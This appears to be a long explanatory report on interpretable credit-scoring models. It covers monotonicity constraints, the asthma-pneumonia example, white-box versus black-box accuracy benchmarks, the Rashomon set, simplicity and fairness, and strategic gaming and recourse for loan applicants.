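In the Lending Club data, constraining the model lowered predicted risk more for people who went on to default than for people who repaid, which helps explain why the constrained model was less accurate. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, two of the researchers, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, add that predicted risk rose for some borrowers whom the unconstrained model had considered safe, often younger people with higher incomes. They say the loss of accuracy was in the second decimal place but don't name the measure. If they mean AUC, the loss is larger than the one Koklev found on loans from the same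 platform, though the two studies may not have constrained the same features.

Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that, in principle, the constraints would not harm people's access to credit. That is plausible for the safest borrowers. A lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20% would approve a borrower whether her predicted risk was 4% or 6%, though she might pay more interest at 6% if the lender sets its rates by predicted risk. For borrowers near the cut-off, a small shift could decide whether they get a loan. The effect on access depends on how many people cross the cut-off in each direction, and an average shift doesn't measure that.

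### Constraints in the wrong direction

Koklev also trained XGBoost with every constraint reversed so that, for instance, a higher income could only raise the predicted risk of default. On average, the reversed constraints reduced AUC by 8.6%, compared with 0.9% for the intended ones. The loss was 21.2% on Give Me Some Credit, 9.7% on Lending Club and 5.6% on the Taiwanese data. It was 2.5% on German credit, where the test set was too small to establish that there was any loss.

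The Polish data were again unusual, because reversing all 41 directions lowered AUC only 1.6 times as much as imposing the intended ones. Koklev takes this to mean that constraining a model on these data lowers AUC substantially in either direction. It could also mean that some of the intended directions were wrong given the other ratios in the model.

If a constraint greatly reduces accuracy, the developer should check its direction. But when all the constraints are tested together, good ones can hide the effect of a bad one. For the Taiwanese credit cards, Koklev required predicted risk to rise with the customer's credit limit, reasoning that larger limits mean greater exposure. Banks usually give higher limits to customers they consider safer, so this constraint may account for part of the 1.1% loss.

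Conversely, if a constraint lowers accuracy because the records are misleading, dropping it to recover that accuracy could be dangerous.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the systems learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that this was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, they would have been in much greater danger.

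A test on held-out records can't expose this problem, because those patients received the same treatment as the patients in the training data. A model that repeats the mistake will score better. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of patients with asthma die under the usual intensive care but 20% would die at home, and 11% of otherwise similar patients without asthma die. A hospital plans to admit everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. If a constraint prevents asthma from lowering the prediction, the model will give patients with asthma roughly the same risk as similar patients without it.

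| For patients with asthma | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of death | 5% | 11% |
| Brier score on old records | 0.0475 | 0.0511 |
| Hospital's decision | Treat at home | Admit to intensive care |
| Deaths per 100 patients | 20 | 5 |

The constraint makes the Brier score for these patients almost 8% worse but prevents 15 deaths in every 100. The records show how patients fare with the care the hospital currently gives, but the hospital needs to know how they would fare without it.

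The constraint only stops asthma from lowering a patient's predicted risk, and the model still doesn't recover the true risk of 20%. Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the effect of asthma or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) also proposes adding a feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining. According to the paper, the new model should then show that asthma by itself makes death more likely. A record of earlier specialist care might work, since it could account for the benefit that the first model attributed to asthma.

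A monotonicity constraint corrects the effect of asthma, but a developer has to know that asthma needs one, and a readable model can reveal that. The 1990s researchers found the problem because one of their systems produced rules that people could read. They could have corrected their more accurate neural networks for asthma, but decided against using them on patients because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. When Caruana and colleagues trained a readable additive model on records of 14,199 patients, they found two more suspicious effects: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care.

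Lenders' records could mislead in a similar way. If a lender approves people with past defaults only after a loan officer has checked them carefully, those who get loans may repay unusually well. A model could then learn to treat a past default as a good sign, and a monotonicity constraint that prevents this might lower its accuracy on the lender's old records.

Treatment can also put dips in a curve that would otherwise rise. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) plots the risk of death in intensive care against systolic blood pressure. The risk jumps near 175, 200 and 225, and the paper suggests this is probably because doctors start treatments at these levels. Risk rises as blood pressure approaches each level, then drops a little once most patients above it are getting stronger treatment. A monotonic model would smooth out the dips, making it less accurate for patients under current care but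 safer for deciding who needs that care.

Developers can't always tell whether a strange pattern comes from treatment or noise. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) constrained a score that included the Glasgow Coma Scale, where 3 is the deepest coma. Without the constraint, patients at 3 appeared to be at lower risk than patients at 6. The paper calls this a realistic reflection of the training data, but also describes the constraint as protection against noise. Either way, doctors would not want the score to rank the most deeply unconscious patients as safer.

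### Risks that are high at both ends

Some relationships are U-shaped, and a monotonicity constraint over the feature's whole range is wrong for them. In the pneumonia model, risk was low for body temperatures between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher below 36°C and much higher above 40.5°C. Risk was also high for both very slow and very fast heart rates. If a developer required risk to rise with temperature, the model could not assign a higher risk to a dangerously cold patient than to an otherwise identical patient with a normal temperature.

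One solution is to apply the constraint to only part of a feature's range. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that lets doctors and data scientists edit the curves of an additive model. A doctor used it on a model trained on a hospital's records of 26,564 patients to predict which children need treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk rose when a child was breathing much faster or much slower than normal for their age. The doctor kept this U shape but made the curve monotonic between 7 and 40 breaths a minute above normal, where it had fluctuated for no medical reason.

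A developer who uses boosted trees could get a similar result by splitting the feature in two. One new feature would measure how far a patient's temperature is above the normal range, the other how far it is below, and predicted risk would have to rise with both. Predicted risk would then be monotonic in each new feature but still U-shaped in temperature.

Wang and colleagues also edited the pneumonia model's age curve. It gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, possibly because the data contained so few of them. The team raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients, and the model's accuracy fell by 0.0004. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients they used to check it, and the model now predicted death for two who had survived. The doctors accepted this because they considered a missed case worse than a false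 alarm. The researchers note that this trade-off would differ in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

Data scientists also disagree about what shape the curves in credit models should have. In a model that Wang and colleagues trained on Lending Club data, the predicted chance of repayment rose as debt grew from 0% to 3% of income, levelled off, and fell between 8% and 40%. They showed the curve to seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance. Five thought the initial rise made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five still flattened it, and one of them explained that "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt". Of the other three, one kept the rise and another wanted to ask finance experts first.

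Koklev's benchmark suggests that flattening this rise would reduce accuracy very little. He required predicted risk to rise with the ratio of debt to income on loans from the same platform, and the three constraints together reduced AUC by at most 0.1%. The edit could matter a great deal to an applicant, because if the model gives lower scores to people with no debt, someone who follows ordinary financial advice and pays off her last loan could lower her score.

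### Do constraints give people more recourse?

None of these studies measured whether constraints helped people obtain a different decision. The closest is *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026), which tested a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return. The researchers made one feature of a patient's disease slightly worse, kept everything else the same, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. Across seven features, it fell in 47.5% of cases without constraints and never fell with them, because the constraints are designed to prevent it. Even for the number of tumours, where the records showed higher risk with more tumours, as doctors expect, the unconstrained model got the direction wrong in 19.7% of cases. A model can therefore respond wrongly to a change in one person's features even when the overall trend is sensible.

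A monotonicity constraint can make a feature's effect go in the right direction without letting more people qualify. For example, suppose two applicants to the invented lender can change only their time in the job, and both have debt payments of 1.

| Applicant | Original curve | Curve after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Income 2.7, two years in the job | Reaches 27 − 15 + 8 = 20 at four years | Never gets above 27 − 15 + 7 = 19 |
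| Income 2.8, six years in the job | Scores 28 − 15 + 2 = 15, and waiting makes it worse | Scores 28 − 15 + 7 = 20 |

Under the original curve, the first applicant has recourse, but only if she applies at just the right time. The constraint turns her refusal into a fixed prediction. The second applicant has no recourse under the original curve but is approved immediately under the constraint. The lender could restore the first applicant's recourse by lowering its threshold to 19, but it would also approve other people.

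Koklev has published his benchmark code, so researchers could recreate his pairs of models and run Kothari and colleagues' reachable-set test on both models in each pair. That would show how many refused applicants gain a way to qualify when a lender adds constraints, and how many lose one.

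## Do white-box models predict worse than black-box models?

White-box models often predict somewhat worse than the best black-box models, but the gap depends on the white-box model. Across 14 loan data sets in a 2026 benchmark, the average AUC of plain logistic regression was 0.035 below that of the best boosted trees and 0.05 below that of the best new black box. Additive models come closer and, on some data, match the best black-box models.

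### Rudin's two cases

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. She says simple methods often predict about as well as complex ones when the data are structured, the features are meaningful and the developer has prepared the data properly.

One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared lists of this kind with COMPAS on records of about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Over ten rounds of testing, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by almost two percentage points between rounds, so the half-point difference doesn't show that either is more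 accurate.

COMPAS did no better than a method that used much less information, but it was a weak benchmark. Experts designed it from surveys, without machine learning, and both methods were wrong about a third of the defendants. Rudin also cites two studies in which readable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well, which is better evidence for her claim.

The three rules are also flawed because their predictions are not monotonic in age, which anyone can see by reading them. A woman with two prior offences gets a favourable prediction at 20, an unfavourable one at 21 and a favourable one again at 24.

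Rudin's other case is a 2018 FICO competition with data on about 10,000 applicants. According to Rudin, FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes an entry that used no black box, because each of the 23 features already had a clear meaning. The team built an additive model with monotonicity constraints, which assigns points according to the range each feature's value falls in. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) gives the AUC of this model and competing models.

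| Model | Original features | Features split into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic additive model | – | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Single decision tree | 0.757 | 0.771 |

Splitting the features into ranges raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.030. After that, logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network performed almost equally well. The single decision tree did clearly worse, so not every readable model predicted well.

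Rudin warns that researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than competing ones, and her team ran this comparison. But Kothari and colleagues, who had no additive model of their own to promote, also found that logistic regression and XGBoost tied on FICO's data.

A benchmark can also understate the value of readability, because it holds the data fixed. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on any given version of the data. Because the team could read its models, it found and corrected errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more than switching methods did.

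### What larger loan benchmarks found

Both cases are now out of date, since much stronger black boxes exist. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default data sets. TabPFN-3 performed best overall, and CatBoost was the best of the boosted trees. TabPFN-3 is a foundation model, meaning that its makers trained it in advance on a huge number of other tables.

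The last two columns of the table illustrate what the AUCs would mean for a lender's decisions if 20% of its applicants would default. These columns are not results from the benchmark.

| Model | Average AUC | Defaults per 1,000 loans | Good borrowers refused per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 103 | 215 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 87 | 166 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 81 | 158 |

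The default estimates assume that the lender approves the half of its applicants with the best scores, and that the scores of good and bad borrowers follow bell curves of equal width. Under these assumptions, the lender would see 16 more defaults per 1,000 loans with logistic regression than with CatBoost, and 22 more than with TabPFN-3. Near these models' AUCs, each 0.01 increase in AUC prevents four or five defaults per 1,000 loans.

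The last column uses the thresholds that Baesens and colleagues chose for each model. Logistic regression caught 65% of defaulters on average, CatBoost 66% and TabPFN-3 67%. But only 38% of the people logistic regression flagged defaulted, compared with 44% for CatBoost and 46% for TabPFN-3. At these thresholds, applicants who would have repaid lose most from the weaker model, so anyone who cares about decision subjects has a reason to care about accuracy too.

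Logistic regression's AUC is 4.7% lower than CatBoost's, a much larger drop than monotonicity constraints usually caused in Koklev's tests. This gap probably overstates how much predictive performance a lender loses by choosing a white-box model, because Baesens and colleagues didn't split numerical features into ranges for logistic regression and tested no additive models. For data sets with more than 99 features, they compressed the features into mathematical combinations, which would make even a logistic regression hard to interpret.

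The gap also depends on how much data the lender has. When Baesens and colleagues cut their larger data sets to 750 records, logistic regression scored 0.673, CatBoost 0.677 and TabPFN-3 0.700. In another test, they removed defaulters until defaulters made up only 0.25% of borrowers. Logistic regression then scored higher than CatBoost, 0.689 to 0.683, but TabPFN-3 still scored highest, at 0.718.

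Logistic regression best predicted the overall default rate, with an average error of less than 0.1 percentage points. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 data sets, by an average of 1.4 points. The underestimate doesn't affect the ranking of borrowers, and a lender can correct it afterwards, but a bank that used the raw predictions would set aside too little money for losses.

### How close do additive models come?

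An additive model can't represent a pattern in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose 10% of borrowers default if their income and debts are both low or both high, and 30% default if only one is high. If the four groups are the same size, neither feature matters on average, so the best additive model predicts 20% for everyone. A pairwise term for income and debts would fix this. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse when patterns involving several features dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

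*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) systematically reviews studies that compared the two on real tabular data. It reaches a similar conclusion, that using an additive model reduces performance modestly in many applications.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. They built an additive model with a term for every pair of features and ran it on 300 data sets. The model ranked 7th of 32 methods at predicting categories and 11th of 29 at predicting numbers, with results comparable to those of leading boosted trees.

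That is impressive, but it is doubtful whether the model is a white box, since with 20 features it has 190 surfaces as well as 20 curves. Dimitriadis and colleagues say that a version with only the 20 curves, which an applicant could read, did worse, but they don't say by how much, so we don't know its rank.

They also tested what happens when new cases differ from the training data. On 22 data sets, they removed a region from the training data and tested the models' predictions inside it. Their model's performance fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22. The average advantage is large, but more than half of it comes from two data sets, one on laptop prices and one on treasury data. All 22 tasks involved predicting a number, so it is uncertain whether a lender would see the same benefit when it starts serving a new type of customer.

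### Foundation models for tables

TabPFN has already learned patterns from artificial tables. To make a prediction, it takes in the lender's records of past borrowers together with the new applicant's features and applies those patterns in one pass, without first fitting a rule to the records as models usually do.

*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 data sets, found that neural networks and foundation models matched or beat boosted trees. The lead has since grown. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), by the model's developer, Prior Labs, reports that the model has an Elo rating of 1866 on TabArena, against 1404 for the best tuned boosted trees. In chess, where Elo ratings originated, a 462-point lead means winning about 93% of the time.

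A model can beat another on most data sets and still be only slightly better. On a TabArena data set about Polish company bankruptcies, TabPFN-3.5 trails a rival, but an AUC above 0.997 leaves almost nothing to gain. Baesens and colleagues' results for the previous version give a better idea of the stakes in lending. That version beat CatBoost on 13 of their 14 data sets, but by an average of only 0.015.

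Lenders use old loans to judge new applicants, and TabPFN-3.5's lead is least certain for this kind of prediction. On another benchmark, carefully tuned neural networks still did best when the test cases came from a later period than the training data, although TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods on data sets of up to 100,000 rows. Baesens and colleagues divided their loans into five parts and tested on each in turn, and they recommend that future benchmarks test on later periods.

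TabPFN-3.5 is almost completely opaque to a loan applicant. It has 220 million parameters, and its prediction about her depends on every past borrower whose record the lender supplies.

Prior Labs' TabArena tables include no additive or linear models, so they can't be used to measure how far behind a good white-box model is. Billa and colleagues observe that most benchmarks focus on general-purpose methods rather than interpretable ones. As a remedy, Rudin has proposed that anyone who introduces a black-box model for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

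### The Rashomon set

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate white boxes exist. For a given data set, many different models may predict almost equally well. Researchers call these the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime:

Rashomon set = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error of the best model + ε }

Here F is the collection of models under consideration and ε is the loss of accuracy that the developer will accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the Rashomon set. Rudin argues that a large and varied Rashomon set probably includes some models that a simple model can closely imitate, and so probably includes a simple model.

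A white-box model is more likely to predict as well as a black-box model when the data are noisy. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios because of how people train models. When outcomes are noisy, complex models fit chance patterns, so analysts choose simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those predict about equally well. Lending data are noisy in this way, since people default because of illnesses and divorces that lenders cannot predict from a credit file.

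The size of the set is hard to calculate directly. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests treating similar results from many different methods on the same data as an indirect sign that the set is large. Methods do get similar results on FICO's data. But methods can also agree because they all miss the same pattern. In Baesens and colleagues' benchmark, CatBoost, LightGBM and the two best conventional neural networks scored within 0.003 of one another, but TabPFN-3 scored 0.015 higher than the best of them.

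The set also shrinks when someone finds a better model, because each model is compared with the best one. If a lender had accepted a loss of 0.035 when CatBoost was the best model available, plain logistic regression would just have qualified on these averages. If TabPFN-3 is the standard instead, the lender would have to accept a loss of 0.05 for logistic regression to qualify. That benchmark did not include an additive model, so whether one would qualify at 0.01 or 0.02 is unknown.

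Even if a simple, accurate model exists, the developer has to find it. The software behind the three-rule list minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The comparison with COMPAS used a λ of 0.005, so a rule was worth adding only if it corrected at least 0.5% of the predictions. Finding the best list is hard in general, but the software did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

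When many models are similarly accurate, the one developers choose affects recourse, because the number of people who cannot change their predictions can vary greatly between models. Rudin welcomes this freedom to choose because experts can add their own requirements without losing accuracy.

### When simplifying makes a rule less fair

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that for any rule that is simple by their definition, some more complex rule selects better applicants and also selects more from a disadvantaged group.

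Suppose a lender leaves savings out of its rule to keep the rule short, and 200 applicants get the same score. Of these, 100 are from a better-off group, A, and 100 are from a disadvantaged group, D. In both groups, 90% of applicants with savings would repay, compared with 60% of those without. Sixty people in group A have savings, and 30 in group D do. The lender can afford to approve 30 of the 200.

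| How the lender chooses the 30 | Loans to group D | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring savings | 15 | 73.5% |
| Ignoring savings, but preferring the group that repays more | 0 | 78% |
| At random among everyone with savings | 10 | 90% |
| Members of group D with savings first | 30 | 90% |

The last row beats the first on both measures, as the theorem implies. The second row illustrates Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other result. A lender that knows about savings learns nothing more from group membership, but one that ignores savings can use membership as a clue and gains by discriminating against group D. They connect this to a field experiment on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. After the laws took effect, the racial gap in employer callbacks grew.

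The third row shows what a lender would normally get by switching to a more detailed model, and it gives group D fewer loans than the simple rule does. The theorem implies that some complex rule is better for both accuracy and equity, but not that an ordinary black box is. The rule in the last row treats two people with the same savings differently because of their groups, which US credit law would generally forbid if the groups were races or sexes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that for other kinds of disadvantage, such as where someone lives, taking the group into account can be standard practice.

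The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- A person's true merit depends only on the features, and their group makes no further difference.
- The better a combination of features is, the more common it is in group A relative to group D.
- No two different sets of people have exactly the same average merit by coincidence.
- A simple rule sorts people into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's true average.

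The last assumption covers small decision trees and rules that drop features. It doesn't cover a scorecard or additive model that gives points for every feature, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that other definitions of simplicity may lead to different results. The assumption also means the lender knows each average exactly. A real lender has to estimate them, and if it divides its borrowers too finely, the estimates will mostly reflect chance. The theorem doesn't quantify the loss from simplicity, which could be tiny for a rule that leaves out only weak features.

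### Tables, images and text

Rudin limits her strongest claim to tabular data whose features are meaningful on their own, such as income or the number of late payments. A pixel means nothing by itself, and she accepts that deep learning has greatly improved accuracy on images and speech.

She still thinks that image models can become more interpretable without becoming less accurate. Her example is a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. These networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A person can see which comparisons the network made and how much each one counted, but not how it calculated the similarity between two heads, so it isn't strictly a white box.

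Text falls between the two. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN's lead over other methods is larger on tables with columns of free text than on tables with images. A lender that asks applicants to describe their business in their own words may therefore gain more from a black box than a lender that collects only numbers. The lender could also turn the text into a few meaningful features first. The New York data included free-text repair tickets, and the most accurate models Rudin's team found were sparse models built on features the team had worked out by hand.

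## What happens when people act on the rule, or the rule changes?

When a lender tells refused applicants how to qualify, some will reapply as safer borrowers and others will only look safer. The applicant to the invented lender, who scored 17 and needs 20, could reach 20 by paying off a loan, which would cut her monthly debt payments by 200. She could also reach 20 by replacing that loan with one from her brother, who doesn't report to any credit agency. Paying off the loan is an improvement, because it also raises her real chance of repaying the lender. Borrowing from her brother is gaming, because it raises her score while she owes as much as before.

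Monotonicity constrains only the score, not repayment, so it makes gaming just as dependable as improvement.

### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model gaming as a game with two moves. The decision maker publishes a rule, and then each person may change their features at a cost. Approval is worth 1 to them and refusal is worth −1, so approval instead of refusal is a gain of 2. A refused person therefore moves from x to an approved profile y only if

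cost(x, y) < 2

The decision maker wants to classify people correctly according to their original features.

In their example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. Suppose it wants families with at least 100 books, a book costs $10, and parents will spend anything under $500 to get a place. If the cut-off is 100, a family with 51 books buys 49 more and gets in. If the school moves the cut-off to 149, a family with 100 books will buy the 49 it needs, but a family with 99 would need 50 and won't bother. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted.

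Hardt and colleagues give a fast method for finding a near-optimal rule when costs, like these, depend only on how expensive the old and new profiles are. They prove that the problem is NP-hard for costs in general.

The solution is accurate but wasteful, because families with 100 to 148 books have to spend up to $490 on more books to get a place the school always meant to give them. The model also treats every change as gaming, so it counts no benefit to the school if a child reads the books.

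### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a rule encourages as

improvement = average outcome after people respond to the rule − average outcome before

If 70 of 100 applicants would have repaid before the lender published its rule and 76 would repay afterwards, the improvement is 0.06. If the improvement is zero or less, the rule encourages gaming. The term isn't a moral judgement, and gaming can even correct a mistake. If the lender wrongly refused someone who would always have repaid, and she then changes only her score, she games the rule but the lender's decision becomes correct.

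The running example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing builds skill, the rule produces better programmers, but if skilled people simply contribute more, applicants will spend time on work that teaches them nothing. The company's records could look the same in both cases.

Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing rules that reward improvement requires working out which features cause which. Suppose a method could always find such a rule or report that none exists. To learn whether contributions cause skill, the company could set skill as the outcome and specify that contributions are the only feature people can change. The method would find a rule if contributions build skill, and report that none exists if skill leads to contributions. Repeating this for every pair of directly linked features would reveal the direction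 of every causal link, which records alone generally can't do.

The proof assumes that whenever one thing causes another, some change to the cause improves the effect on average. The task may still be possible, since a company can run experiments or draw on what experts know.

Miller and colleagues show, however, that a rule can encourage improvement even if it uses only a symptom, provided that the easiest way to change the symptom involves changing the cause. A record of late payments doesn't make anyone less able to repay, but for many people the easiest way to avoid late payments may be to spend less than they earn. Checking whether each feature is a cause is therefore not enough to tell whether a rule encourages improvement.

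### Which effort can a monotonic score encourage?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask what a scoring rule can achieve when the evaluator sees only features and not the effort behind them. A person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, and each feature depends on that effort:

Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … + αₘᵢxₘ)

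Here xⱼ is the effort spent on action j, and αⱼᵢ is how much that action contributes to feature i. No action lowers any feature, and each fᵢ always rises with its input but may have diminishing returns.

In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each of the test and homework scores, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score only, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score only. The table shows how much an hour of each activity adds to the final grade if there are no diminishing returns.

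| Weight on the test | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Studying is never the quickest way for the student to raise either mark, but it is the best use of time if both count equally. If only one counted, the student would always do better by cheating or copying. A very short scorecard may have the same weakness, because an applicant has to fake only one or two features.

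Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can replace an hour of study with 0.4 hours of each, get the same marks and have 0.2 hours left. No monotonic rule can then make studying the best choice, because the student can always use the spare time to score higher.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If any monotonic rule makes a given division of effort optimal, some linear rule with non-negative weights does too. When no substitute takes less effort, linear programming can find weights under which no other action raises the score more per unit of effort. Because returns diminish, the student can't do better with a very different plan either. So a lender whose only aim is to encourage particular behaviour gains nothing from a more complicated monotonic score.

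In lending, a rule that works for one applicant may not work for another, because suitable weights depend on the applicant's budget and on the curves fᵢ. Whether such weights exist at all doesn't depend on either. The lender must also know how each action affects each feature, which requires causal knowledge. The weights that encourage good behaviour may not be the ones that best predict repayment.

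"Monotonic" also has a stricter meaning here than in the rest of the field. From every point, raising at least one feature must strictly raise the person's reward. An approval threshold doesn't qualify, because an applicant who has reached 20 gains nothing by going further. The theorem is a better fit for a lender that lowers its interest rate as the score rises than for one that only says yes or no. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies yes-or-no decisions, including cases in which people don't fully understand the rule or what causes what.

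A score can encourage behaviour that is neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about a child welfare tool that counts a family's use of public services, such as food stamps, towards its risk score. Families may avoid help they need so that the tool doesn't label them high-risk.

### When recourse leads to more mistakes

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) proves that recourse can raise a model's error rate even when people truly improve. The usual advice takes people to the nearest approved profile, on the boundary between approval and refusal, where the model is least certain.

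Suppose a lender's cutoff for approval is a 50% chance of repaying, and it refuses 100 applicants who each have a 30% chance. The table shows what happens if they all follow the advice.

| | Repay | Default | Lender's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse, all refused | – | – | 30 who would have repaid |
| Recourse, and their chances rise to 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Recourse, but their chances stay at 30% | 30 | 70 | 70 |

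The theorem covers the best possible model for the data when both kinds of mistake count equally. A version for imperfect models requires that most of the people who take up recourse were correctly refused, by a margin that depends on how accurate the decision boundary is.

The last row is bad for the lender, but the middle row is harder to judge. If the lender gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default, it breaks even on these 100 loans, just as it did by refusing everyone. Fifty people have a loan they can repay, and fifty have defaulted. Whether that is harmful overall depends on how much worse a default is for a borrower than a refusal, which an error rate doesn't measure. Fokkema and colleagues leave it to future work to develop separate measures for users and decision makers.

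In their experiments, errors usually rose. On census data, logistic regression's error rate went from 21% or 22% to between 30% and 35%, depending on the method used to generate advice. Errors sometimes fell, especially where the original model was poor. With one method, the error rate of boosted trees fell from 15% to 5%. Errors may also have fallen on the Give Me Credit data, but the estimates were too uncertain to tell. The researchers assumed that everyone truly improved and estimated the outcomes with a separate model, rather than following real people.

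Some researchers have tried to design recourse that guarantees real improvement. Fokkema and colleagues cite such methods by König and others, but point out that improvement isn't enough if people still end up near the boundary. In the example, advice would reduce the lender's mistakes only if it moved applicants to a profile at which more than 70% repay. That would be safer for everyone who followed it, but they would have to change more than approval requires.

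A lender that expects people to act on its advice can cancel the effect by raising its threshold in advance. Suppose everyone can add up to three points to their score, and the invented lender raises its threshold from 20 to 23. People who already had 20 can still qualify, but the applicant with 17 can reach only 20 and is refused again. The same people get loans as before, but those who scored below 23 now have to raise their scores first. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the changes are gaming, the error rate is the same as without recourse and everyone's effort is wasted. If the changes are real improvements, the lender generally ends up with safer borrowers, but the advice may still not help anyone new get a loan.

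### Keeping the rule secret

Lenders often give gaming as a reason to keep their models secret. Hardt and colleagues accept that some tasks may require secrecy, but they don't consider it a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a lot from the decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who have to estimate a secret rule from the data they have and then act on their estimate. Someone with a poor estimate may work hard to improve a feature that has little effect on the decision.

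The case for keeping the rule secret is weakest when the features are hard to fake. If applicants can lower their recorded debts only by owing less, the lender benefits when applicants know that debts matter.

Lenders also have a commercial reason for secrecy, because competitors could copy a readable model. Zhong and colleagues describe a method for giving truthful but unrevealing explanations. It starts with the rule that led to the refusal and adds a few more conditions that are true of the applicant, chosen so that the explanation covers as few other people as possible. If an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, the lender reuses it.

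Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit data sets against attackers who could submit 2,000 invented applications. On the two larger sets, the attackers' copies of the model were usually less accurate than copies made when the lender disclosed the actual rule behind each refusal. The difference was less clear on the third set, which has only 480 people. The explanations were never false, whereas explanations from LIME, when applied to other people, wrongly predicted refusal for about 20% of those whom the model for FICO's data approved. No method fully protects a model, because an attacker with enough queries can copy it without any explanations.

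Zhong and colleagues argue against promising recourse. They say that loan applicants generally can't change their credit history or job status, and that a bank doesn't know how hard any change would be for a particular applicant. Telling someone that changing a certain feature would reverse the decision also reveals that the model uses that feature, and a bank that fears its model will be copied might switch to a black box with unfaithful explanations. They also point out that the law requires explanations but not recourse.

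Their point about disclosure is the strongest. Barocas and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to applicants, also warn that offering many alternatives, or a tool for trying out changes, could reveal enough to reconstruct the model. The claim about credit history and jobs is overstated, because both change with time and many people can make their payments on time for a year. Zhong and colleagues themselves list improving one's situation among the benefits of their explanations, but adding irrelevant conditions to an explanation makes it harder to tell what to improve.

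### When the model changes

An applicant who follows honest advice and truly becomes more likely to repay can still be rejected if the lender has a new model by the time she returns. Lenders routinely retrain their models, for example after a recession. Barocas and colleagues note that borrowers can also cause retraining if many of them change their behaviour in response to the lender's explanations.

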